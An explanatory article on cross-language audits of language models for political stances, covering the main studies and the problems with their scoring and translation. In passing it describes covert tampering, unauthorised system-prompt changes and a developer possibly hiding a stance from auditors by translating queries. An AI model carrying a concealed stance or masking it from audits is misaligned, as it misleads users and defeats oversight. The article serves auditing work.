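# Auditing language models for imposed value stances by comparing their answers across languages

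## What a comparison across languages can reveal

In a cross-language audit, someone asks a language model the same contested question in two or more languages and compares the answers. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o questions about China's leaders and institutions, such as whether China is an autocracy, in English and in Chinese. The answer to the Chinese version was the more favourable to China 84% of the time.

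Sometimes the difference between languages is more obvious. In August 2026 the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, asked nine chatbots for yes-or-no answers to fifteen questions on which Japan and China disagree. *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳, 2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi, when asked in Chinese, denied in nine of ten tries that serious human rights abuses take place in Xinjiang. When asked in English and in Japanese, it declined to answer all ten times in each language. Most of the other models said in every language that the abuses take place.

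An answer's *stance* is the side it favours on a contested question, or how favourably it describes a person, state or institution. A model's *language gap* is the difference between its stances on the same question in two languages. Kimi's English and Japanese replies are *refusals*, answers that decline the request. They have no stance in this sense, so an auditor has to count them separately.

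Researchers have made such comparisons since the early days of ChatGPT. *Red AI?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's English and Chinese answers to 717 questions, which two researchers coded by hand. The answers agreed on 72.6% of the questions about China, a lower rate than for science or American politics. Later auditors also varied the wording and the *persona*, meaning the identity or political role that the prompt gives the model or the user. These methods are attractive because anyone who can question a commercial chatbot can use them, without access to the inside of the model or to its training data, which companies rarely disclose.

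An auditor wants to learn from the answers whether somebody deliberately put a stance into the model, perhaps in secret. A difference between the answers in different languages is at best indirect evidence of that, because a model can acquire a stance in several ways.

### Where a stance can enter

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with base training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. If most of the Chinese text about a Chinese institution praises it, a base model will tend to continue a Chinese sentence about that institution with praise. The available text differs greatly between languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.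 Someone can also deliberately influence the model at this stage, by choosing which documents go into the training set or by flooding the web with text for models to pick up.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, the *post-trained model*. The developer shows it example answers, has people or other models rate its replies, and trains it to refuse requests that the developer considers harmful. A stance can enter through a written rule, such as one about the right answer on Taiwan, through opinions the raters share, or as a by-product of training for caution. Alibaba's Qwen3 shows an apparent trace of such a rule. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a China Media Project investigation in which Qwen3, when asked about China, produced instructions to itself such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive." When it was asked about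 the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instructions changed to "neutral and objective."

The remaining layers act at run time and do not change the trained model. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message. In May 2025 xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it towards South Africa's racial politics, and called the change unauthorised. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the pages they retrieve can introduce a stance into the reply.

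An *output filter* is a separate program that checks a model's text and can delete it. In AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), testers asked nine models in Spanish and Chinese about feminism in China, and twice saw text appear and then vanish, which is what such a filter would produce. None of the three Chinese chatbots in RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* gave any information about the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo when asked about him; the stock reply suggested changing the subject. A user cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from software around it.

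The results therefore depend on what the auditor tests. An auditor who uses the public app sees the combined effect of every layer, but one who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs them on a private computer sees only the trained model, without the effects of the company's system prompt or filter.

### Existence, origin and intent

An *imposed stance*, or mandate, is a stance that a developer, government or intruder deliberately trained or instructed a model to take. A *data prior* is a stance that the model absorbed from its training text without its builders choosing it. *Covert tampering* is imposing a stance and concealing it from users and auditors. Many imposed stances are not covert, since a company may publish its rules or a law may require them.

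Some stances fit neither definition. A developer who trains a model to be polite and cautious may unintentionally shift its view of a country, and the resulting stance is neither a mandate nor something absorbed from web text. A stance learned from state propaganda can be a data prior, even though the government intended to influence people. For example, a government may script newspaper articles for human readers, and a model builder may then scrape them along with everything else. The stance would be imposed if the government published the text in order to reach the model.

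An auditor has to ask whether the model has the stance, at which stage the stance entered, and whether anyone intended it. Discussions of AI bias often conflate these questions. Asking the model repeatedly and scoring its answers carefully can settle whether the stance exists. Finding the stage takes more evidence, such as the base model for comparison or the training text. Intent is harder still to establish and may require documents or witnesses, because the same training data can result from a plan or from carelessness.

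*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek favoured Beijing's narrative more in English than in Chinese, with a bias of 40 percentage points, the largest of any model tested. Training text alone would be expected to produce the opposite result, since mainland sources dominate the Chinese web. The study suggests, as speculation, that the developer may have tuned the English answers for foreign audiences. Cowhig raised a similar possibility in *2026: Querying DeepSeek in English and Chinese* (2026), citing an old Chinese maxim about treating insiders and outsiders differently.

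The reversed gap counts against a pure data prior, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan aimed at foreigners. A company that applied one set of political rules everywhere, but wrote most of its training examples in English, could produce the same pattern. Margaret Roberts, a co-author of the state media study, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the study's results are no evidence that AI companies "set out to curry favor with those governments". That lack of evidence doesn't show that the companies had no such intent.

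### Rival causes of a language gap

Answers can differ across languages because of differences in training text or in what live web search returns. In the Japanese test, 33.8% of answers to Chinese questions matched the Chinese government's position, against 21.6% in English and 16.8% in Japanese. These chatbots cited web pages, and 22% of the sources they cited for Chinese questions had addresses ending in .cn. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that chatbots cited the Chinese sites of Russia's state outlet Sputnik nine times in Mandarin answers and never cited Sputnik in English. A gap caused by search could change quickly, with no change to the model, if a ministry opened its website to AI crawlers.

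Post-training can make a model's answers differ across languages when most of it happens in one language. Suppose a developer uses English examples to train a model to give balanced answers, and the training carries over only partly to Chinese. The Chinese answers will then stay closer to what the base model learned. The answers differ because the developer corrected the English ones more thoroughly, even though nobody imposed a stance in Chinese.

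Safety training can also be uneven across languages, so a model may refuse a request in one language and comply with it in another. Business Ghana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes a test in which a developer known as xlr8harder sent models 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B complied with most of them in English but only about half in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, was also less likely to comply in Chinese.

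A model may also use the language as a clue to where the user lives. The Argument asked DeepSeek for advice, posing as someone whose sister thinks it dangerous to attend a rally. In English, DeepSeek advised being "calm, loving, and confident". In Chinese, it still suggested ways to reassure the sister, but it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going. One can read this as political control or as sensible advice to someone who, judging by the language, probably faces Chinese police.

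There is some evidence that models reason about local law. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, in tests Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia, ten commercial models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, against 14% for five freer ones. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to produce flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The Board varied the country in the request, not the language, so it is a guess, though a natural one, that changing the language would have a similar effect.

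Translation can also change a model's answers, and its effect is easy to underrate. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked models to say which of two countries had acted more justifiably in short invented disputes. They had Claude translate the disputes into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. They scored the answers in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other, where 0 is neutral and +1 is about 2.7 to 1 in favour. With the French model Mistral 7B, putting only the story into Chinese and leaving the question in English moved the score for China from −3.02 to −0.03. The translated story accounted for nearly all of the shift between the English and Chinese versions, though the size of the shift is uncertain because in English Mistral gave little probability to either of the permitted answers. The comparison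 also can't separate the effect of the Chinese language from that of the Xinhua style, and Bladon and Bent warn that using one language model to translate tests for others introduces a circularity.

The scoring method can also create a false difference. Bladon and Bent measured the probability that a model's first fragment of text is "A" or "B". The chat version of Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, often opens with a bracket, as in "(A)". Its score by this method was −0.22, which looked like a move towards China from the base model's −0.47. When they supplied the bracket and measured the next fragment, the score was −0.72, a move away from China.

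Studies of longer answers have a different weak point, the *model judge*, a language model that rates or compares other models' answers. *Model Audit*, the state media team's companion page, reports a repeat of the team's test with 2026 models, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in one or both languages. The team dropped those prompts because a judge typically rates a substantive answer above a refusal, which would have made a difference in willingness to answer look like a difference in stance.

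### Splitting the score into parts

A simple sum helps to keep these causes apart. Treat it as a bookkeeping device and not as a finding from the literature. Let the score say how strongly a model *m*, asked in language *l*, favours one side on topic *t*. Then:

score(*m*, *l*, *t*) = T(*t*) + L(*l*, *t*) + M(*m*, *t*) + D(*m*, *l*, *t*) + noise

T is the typical stance on the topic across all models and languages. L is the shift that models share when the language changes, such as a drift towards Beijing's view in Chinese. M is how far one model departs from the others on that topic equally in every language. D is the remaining difference specific to one model in one language. By convention, L averages to zero over the languages, and so does each model's D. Noise is the variation between repeated tries. An auditor who asks each question only once cannot separate noise from D, which is a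 good reason to ask ten times, as the Japanese team did.

The causes should then leave different marks:

| Cause | Term it should mainly move |
|---|---|
| Training text that leans one way in one language | L, or D if one developer used unusual text |
| Web search that finds different sources | L, or D if the chatbots search differently |
| Post-training mainly in one language | D, or L if most developers do the same |
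| Uneven safety training | D, often as refusals |
| A guess about the user's country | L if most models make it, otherwise D |
| A slanted translation | L, since every model reads the same sentence |
| Scoring | L for a biased judge, M or D for an odd answer format |
| A stance imposed equally in every language | M |
| A stance imposed in one language | D and M together |

A language gap is the Chinese score minus the English score. T and M are the same in both languages, so they cancel, leaving only L, D and noise. A stance imposed equally in every language is part of M, so the gap cannot reveal it.

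Suppose ten models answer one question about a government in English and Chinese, and each is scored by the log-odds of a pro-government answer. Seven models are ordinary. The developer of model P has added 2 to its score in both languages, which multiplies the odds of a pro-government answer by about 7.4. The developer of model Q has added 2 in Chinese only. Model R has learned one fixed answer, which scores +2.5 in any language. If the median of the ten models is taken as typical, T is 0, and L is −0.5 in English and +0.5 in Chinese.

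| Invented model | English | Chinese | Language gap | M | D (English / Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary models | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| P, +2 in both languages | +1.5 | +2.5 | 1.0 | +2 | 0 / 0 |
| Q, +2 in Chinese only | −0.5 | +2.5 | 3.0 | +1 | −1 / +1 |
| R, one fixed answer | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 |

An auditor who looked only at gaps would catch Q but miss P and R. P has the same gap as the ordinary models, so its imposed stance has not widened it. R has no gap and would rank as the most consistent of the ten models, even though it has the strongest stance in English and no model has a stronger one in Chinese.

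DeepSeek V4 Pro comes close to R. On *Model Audit*, the judges preferred its Chinese answers about China to its English ones only 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no gap, because its English answers were already strongly favourable, with phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". When Messing, one of the team, compared nine current models within each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. In Bladon and Bent's test, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 scored +2.91 for China in English and +1.92 in Chinese. Both scores favour China, but the Chinese score is lower, so the gap points away from China. A developer could also remove a gap on purpose. Waight and colleagues note that a company might translate every question behind the scenes, which would hide the gap but leave the influence in place.

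The remedy is to compare models as well as languages. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports that when asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered no, while DeepSeek described the official "whole-process people's democracy". M captures this kind of difference between models, which no subtraction within one model would have shown.

Together, the two comparisons can also help show how much of a gap is specific to the suspected model. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) reports almost no propaganda in English from either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini-high (one and two answers in 1,200). In Chinese, both models produced some, and R1 produced about 1.5 times as much as o3-mini-high. Most of the rise is therefore common to both models. Only R1's excess needs an explanation specific to DeepSeek, and it could still come from DeepSeek's choice of text, its post-training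 or a deliberate rule. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes the more general point that a developer's home region affects the training data, supported languages and moderation policy together, which makes it hard for outsiders to separate their effects.

An auditor cannot assume that the shared terms measure the data prior and the deviations measure what the developer imposed. As the table of causes shows, one slanted sentence in a translation can push every model the same way. Developers are also not independent of each other. They may adopt similar norms about what a safe or balanced answer is, translate the same English training prompts, or train on text from a competitor's model, which can pass on its stances. Suppose the seven ordinary models in the example had learned P's +2 in both languages from its answers. The typical scores would then be +1.5 in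 English and +2.5 in Chinese, P would show no deviation, and an eleventh model with no imposed stance would stand out with an M of −2.

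## Questionnaire studies in several languages

Most researchers who compare a model across languages give it a fixed questionnaire. Every model answers the same items in every language, and a scoring rule turns the answers into numbers that can be compared. Researchers most often use the Political Compass, a popular online test of 62 statements about subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. Test-takers must answer each statement with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". The test produces an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

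Other researchers use questions from real referendums or voting-advice statements, which European election websites publish to match voters with parties. A few ask a model to rate a topic from 0 to 100.

### How an answer becomes a score

The researcher first needs the items in each language, either from an official version of the questionnaire or from a translation. A script then sends each item to the model, usually in a separate conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, with an instruction to reply with a single number or word. Careful researchers send each item several times. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the replies vary. At zero the model gives almost the same reply every time, so the researcher learns little about how firm the answer is by repeating the item.

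Item 12 of the Political Compass states that the freer the market, the freer the people. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) list the weights researchers commonly use to score the test. For item 12, strong disagreement counts −8, disagreement −6, agreement 0 and strong agreement +2. The economic score is the sum of the weights over 18 such items, divided by 8, plus 0.38.

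Suppose a model disagrees with item 12 in all four English tries, but in Spanish disagrees twice and agrees twice. The item's average is −6 in English and −3 in Spanish, so this item alone moves the Spanish score 3/8 of a point (about 0.38) to the right. If the model had agreed in all four Spanish tries, the score would have moved by 0.75. A switch from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" moves it by only 0.25. The social score has 43 items and a divisor of 19.5, so a typical switch from "disagree" to "agree" moves it by about 0.3.

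These weights give "Agree" a value of zero on every item, whichever side the statement favours, so a model that agreed with everything would score +0.38 on the economic axis and +2.41 on the social axis. If a model agrees more readily in one language than in another, its scores in that language will move towards those values, and the shift will look like a change in political views.

### Swiss referendums in four languages

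The Swiss government publishes a booklet for every federal vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used these booklets to test nine leading models on 48 referendums held from March 2021 to March 2026. In the main test, each model read the booklet's short summary and had to answer yes or no, once per language, at temperature zero. Eight models gave usable results, while the ninth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the German questions.

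| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
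| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 votes, and Mistral did so on 24. Answers chosen by coin toss would match on about 6. DeepSeek's answers differed across languages on 19% of the votes, but its yes-rates stayed within six percentage points of each other because the switches largely cancelled out. An auditor who compared only these rates would have missed the switches.

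Mistral's 82% in Romansh is inflated. The model refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and Barmettler calculated the rate from the roughly 28 that it answered, of which about 23 were yes. If the refusals counted as no, the rate would fall to about 48%, which is still nearly three times the German rate. Neither figure is clearly right, since the first is accurate only if Mistral would have said yes equally often to the questions it refused, and the second only if a refusal means opposition. Refusals also make Mistral look more consistent, because on votes that it refused in Romansh only the other three answers had to match.

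Mistral's swing may not be political. In German it answered no to 78% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and to 88% of those where yes was the conservative answer. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. A model that tended to answer no in German and yes in Romansh, regardless of a proposal's politics, would show a large difference in yes-rates without favouring either political side in either language.

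If the models had absorbed local opinion along with each language, their German and French answers should have diverged on the votes where German- and French-speaking Switzerland diverged. Barmettler found no such relationship (a correlation of −0.23, not statistically significant), although 48 votes are too few for a strong test. Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences between pairs of languages, and for Llama all of those pairs included Italian.

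Two things complicate the comparison. The title and date of each vote stayed in German in all four versions, so the Romansh prompt was partly German. The results of past referendums may also have been in the models' training data. Barmettler argues that memorization would make answers agree across languages, so it cannot explain Mistral's inconsistency. That is right, but memorization could explain GPT-5.4's consistency. GPT-5.4's German answers matched the actual outcome on 97.9% of the votes, and a model that has memorized the outcome can repeat it in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but for Command A and Llama that check used eight votes each.

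The study's wider aim was to compare the referendums with Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire that scores "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote's 75 questions, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, but most of them agreed more with the centre on the referendums. Barmettler asked the Smartvote questions only in German, so language did not contribute to that difference.

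### The Political Compass in English, Spanish and French

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (October 2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did more than most studies to find out how much of a language gap remains when the wording changes. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, four times each at temperature 0.5, and got usable answers to 3,711 of 3,720 requests. They compared two languages only on items that the model had answered in both, so missing answers alone could not create a difference. In the table, a positive number means further right (economic) or more authoritarian (social) than in English.

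| Model | Economic, Spanish | Economic, French | Social, Spanish | Social, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +4.78 | +0.64 | +4.18 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.94 | −1.46 | −2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −1.72 | −0.58 | −0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.31 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.31 | −1.21 | −2.04 |

All five models stayed on the economic left in all three languages. Only GPT-3.5 in French scored on the authoritarian side, moving from −5.65 to −0.87 economically and from −3.87 to +0.31 socially. Both shifts are towards the scores a model would get by agreeing with everything. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five, may have been more willing to agree in French, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

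The researchers recalculated each shift 10,000 times on random resamples of the items, to see whether a few statements had produced it, and compared its size with the variation between the four tries. Of the 30 shifts, which include those between Spanish and French, 13 passed the resampling check by its loosest standard. The larger ones were also more than twice their standard deviation between tries. In Spanish, the average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.80 points on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis. That is about a tenth of the range of scores in the study, but the models' scores are so close together that it changes their order. Of the ten pairs of models, four or five swapped places when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, though some of those pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

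The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations of the English version. Twelve of the thirteen shifts kept their direction and passed the redraw check again, so quirks of the official translations cannot be the main cause.

Rewording the statements changed the results more. The researchers translated each version into German and back, which changed most statements slightly. GPT-3.5's shift to the economic right in Spanish fell from +2.13 to −0.03. The other four models now moved left in Spanish by 1.0 to 1.9 points, whereas previously only Mistral had clearly done so. Much of this change probably came from the English version, because the reworded English statements raised four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Paraphrasing within one language can therefore move a score as much as changing the language does. On a second online questionnaire,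 from IDRlabs, the models' scores again varied by language, but the shifts differed from those on the first.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues stress that no language moved all the models in one direction. On the social axis, though, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored as more libertarian in Spanish and in French than in English, under the official wording, the machine translation and the paraphrase. All 24 estimates have the same sign, but they are not independent, and several are too small to mean much on their own. Still, the pattern resembles the shared language term L in the sum above, and a shift shared by models from three companies is poor evidence that any one company imposed it.

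*Same Model, Different Politics?*, an April working paper by the same researchers, reports smaller shifts for some of the same models. GPT-3.5 moved 1.05 points to the economic right in Spanish, and Mistral only 0.13. The reason appears to be that Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged the April results over six personas, one neutral and five from Argentine politics. Under the neutral persona alone, Mistral moved 1.75 points to the left, almost exactly as in October, but other personas moved it to the right, bringing the average close to zero. Averaging had the opposite effect on Qwen, which showed no economic shift in October but one of +0.59 in April.

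### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about how much the language of the questions affects a model's answers. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found no overall difference between five Western European languages. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a small effect across 14 languages, roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, as summarised by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, tested 33 languages and found a strong influence. Changing the language spread a model's scores about two and a half times as widely as telling the model to answer as a citizen of another country.

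The choice of languages explains part of this. Studies confined to Western Europe leave out the languages where differences are most expected. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of written passages, covers 16 languages from nine families. In a small informal test from 2026, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 (Opus and the smaller Sonnet) rated topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". The tester collected 20 ratings per topic in each of four languages. When the prompt was in Arabic, homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower, and Islam, Christianity and religion in general scored higher. Cultural differences may not fully explain the results, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which are hard to attribute simply to opinion in China.

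Topics matter as much as languages do. In the same test, the ratings for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed little. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) found a similar split in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, which used questions that human translators had prepared for the European Values Study, a long-running opinion survey. In all eight languages, every model they analysed rejected favouring men over women for jobs. When asked whether adult children have a duty to care for ailing parents, Llama 3.1 8B mostly agreed in three languages and disagreed in five. The researchers suspect that post-training pushes models towards one answer on subjects like discrimination and the environment, but not on work and family. Averaging over both kinds of question makes the effect of language look small. Weeber and colleagues' overall result likewise hides a difference on environmental protection,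 which models favoured more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

Researchers also differ in which models they keep. Labat and colleagues put each question in 5,760 versions, varying the order of the options, the symbols that mark them, the last character of the prompt and the language. They kept seven of more than thirty models, based on how stable their answers were. The most stable, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer in only 59% of the versions, on average. This screening prevents researchers from mistaking noise for an effect of language. But because language was one of the things they varied, a model that answered consistently within each language but differently between languages would have looked unstable and might have been excluded. Screening for stability within each language would avoid this.

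Findings about model size seem to conflict. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven models the official Compass in 14 languages and found more differences between languages in the larger ones. In the rating test, too, the scores of the two bigger models varied more across languages, although the difference was not statistically significant. Labat and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were generally more consistent. Both findings can be true, because a small model that answers half at random will average about the same middling score in every language, while a larger model's steadier answers allow modest differences to show. Size alone does not predict how much a model's answers will vary. In the Swiss study, GPT-5.4 barely changed between languages, while Mistral's and Llama's flagship models changed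 a great deal.

The choice of permitted answers can exaggerate or hide a difference between languages. If a model gives "yes" a 51% probability in German and 49% in French, a yes-or-no question at temperature zero turns this small difference into opposite answers. Since Barmettler asked each question only once per language, some of Mistral's and Llama's switches may be near-ties of this kind. When a neutral option is offered, models may use it more in one language than in another. In *Large Means Left* (2025), neutral answers to German voting-advice statements fell sharply when the researchers translated the statements into English, and negative answers became more common. A scale from 0 to 100 has the same weakness. Sonnet 4.6 rated almost everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

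Some studies that appear to disagree measured different things. Durmus and colleagues found that models gave Western-style answers whether the survey was in English, Russian, Chinese or Turkish, according to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026). A model can remain closest to Western opinion in every language and still shift by a point or two on the Political Compass between languages.

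### Translation errors and missing answers

If a translation error reverses the meaning of an item in a political questionnaire, a model's agreement will look like support for the other side even though its stance has not changed. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of translation errors in knowledge tests. In a Slovenian history question, "without resolve" became "with decision", and in a French medical question, a boy became a female patient. Translation errors may also affect some political views more than others. In earlier work on European Parliament speeches, Lerner and Yvon found that language models translate the mainstream left and right better than the radical left and far right.

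When a questionnaire has few items, each error has a large effect on the result. In the October study, the five most influential statements accounted for 57% of the total movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis. Before looking at any answers, the researchers had marked ten of the 62 statements as differing in meaning between the two versions. Leaving those ten out did not change the direction of any shift that had passed the redraw check. More researchers should test their results this way, since it takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

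Missing answers need the same care, because models do not refuse questions at random. Gemini refused 98% of the brief Swiss questions in German and 54% in Romansh, but only 13% in German when it received the full booklet. Grok showed the opposite pattern in French, refusing few questions when the text was short and at least half when it was longer. Dropping refusals therefore means comparing different sets of questions across languages. Filling the gaps with a neutral value, as Barmettler did for Smartvote, pulls the score towards the middle in whichever language the model refuses more. It is safest to compare only items answered in both languages.

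### Looking for an imposed stance in the scores

The questionnaires show that a model's score is specific to the language and wording of the questions, so testing GPT-5.2 in English measures only the politics of its English answers. Even with flawless translation and no missing answers, the questionnaires could not identify which of the causes described earlier produced a difference between languages, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues make no causal claim.

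Total scores are also poorly suited to finding a stance imposed on a single issue. If a developer trained a model to agree with item 12 in Spanish, where it would otherwise disagree, the economic score would move by 0.75. That would barely stand out, because in the October study the economic gap between Spanish and English varied between tries with a standard deviation of 0.63, averaged over the models. On the social axis, switching one answer typically moves the score by about 0.31, and the standard deviation is 0.33. An auditor would have a better chance comparing answers item by item, since the answer to the same statement would flip in every try. This works only if the questionnaire includes a statement on the issue, and the Political Compass has none about Taiwan or Xinjiang.

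## Studies of free-written answers in several languages

Auditors study written answers because they want to measure the stance that users encounter. People ask chatbots to explain a subject or help them write something, and few ask them to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". A stance can show in the facts a written answer includes and in its tone.

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University, argues that direct questions about opinions are unnatural and that models answer them inconsistently, since even the position of an option in a list can affect the choice. A questionnaire can also detect only the disagreements its questions cover, usually those between left and right. With free-written answers, an auditor can ask about anything, including Taiwan and Xinjiang. But someone then has to turn each text into a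 number, and every way of doing that adds its own errors.

### Turning a text into a score

The most direct method is to have people read the answers. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two annotators per language to label 500 answers, half in English and half in Chinese. The scale ran from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Agreement between the annotators was 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

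People cannot read a hundred thousand answers, so most researchers use a model judge and check its labels against a sample labelled by people. Lim and Röttger compared six candidate judges' labels with their annotators' and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all the answers. It had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean it found every case of every label and never applied one wrongly.

A third method uses *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. An auditor can measure how close an answer is to texts whose stance is known. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, by Shabat, Guy and Radinsky, uses Russian- and Ukrainian-oriented texts about the same wartime events as reference points. An auditor can also train a small classifier on the lists. If the model under test writes the training examples, the auditor doesn't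 have to choose outside reference texts.

### Neutral passages between a model's own arguments

*Clash of Languages*, a study by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, takes this last approach. Eleven models from nine developers in five countries wrote about 14 topics, from democracy and immigration to public transport, in 16 languages. Each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic is a *cell*. For each cell, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 passages in all.

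The researchers assembled the prompts from short phrases. One supporting prompt is for a news article on climate change, focused on mitigation and "supporting environmental policies". Opposing prompts use a word such as "opposing" instead of "supporting", and neutral prompts use a word such as "regarding". Varying this word, the type of text and the aspect of the topic gave 125 possible prompts for each side, from which the researchers drew ten at random.

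Take one cell, such as Mistral Large writing in Greek about climate change. An embedding model turns the 30 passages into lists of numbers. The researchers then fit a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier, to the ten passages for and the ten against. The probe finds the weighting of the numbers that best separates the two groups, and this weighting is the axis. Applied to a neutral passage, it gives a probability *p* that the passage belongs with those in favour, which the researchers convert to a score:

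score = 2*p* − 1

A neutral passage with *p* = 0.5 lies midway and scores 0. One with *p* = 0.7 scores +0.4, so it leans towards the case in favour. The researchers repeat this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and average them over the ten neutral passages to get the cell's *neutral point*.

The ends of each model's axis come from its own arguments for and against, so researchers don't have to translate the answers or decide what a neutral text about climate change would contain. But for the same reason, the method detects some imposed stances poorly. If a developer had slanted everything a model writes about a topic, its arguments for and against would shift along with its neutral passages, and the neutral passages could stay at the same point on the axis.

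The probe works better on averages than on single texts. In 95% of the cells, the passages in favour scored higher on average than those against. Given one unseen passage from each side, the probe ranked the pair correctly about 79% of the time. Three people also rated neutral passages in four languages. Their ratings of single passages correlated only weakly with the probe's scores (0.31 to 0.37), whereas the ratings of the two people who rated English passages correlated at 0.64 with each other. Averaging by topic raised the correlations with the probe to between 0.51 and 0.77.

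The main result is a breakdown of the variance in the neutral scores, which fits the terms of the sum in the first section:

| Source of variation | Share of total variance | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 3.13% | T |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.43% | L |
| Model, alone or combined with topic | 0.10% | M |
| Model combined with language | 1.33% | D |
| Differences between passages in one cell | 88.02% | noise |

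The first four rows make up the systematic variance, which is only 12% of the total. Language accounts for 62% of this, topic for 26%, and everything that involves the choice of model for 12%. The variance in the last row comes mostly from the prompts' wording, because the ten passages in a cell come from ten different prompts. Setting the temperature to zero hardly reduced it.

No language leaned the same way on every topic. On democracy, Arabic passages leaned most in favour (+0.71) and Japanese passages most against (−0.96). On AI regulation, Japanese scored highest of all 16 languages and Arabic scored slightly below zero. Averaging over topics would therefore hide most of the effect of language.

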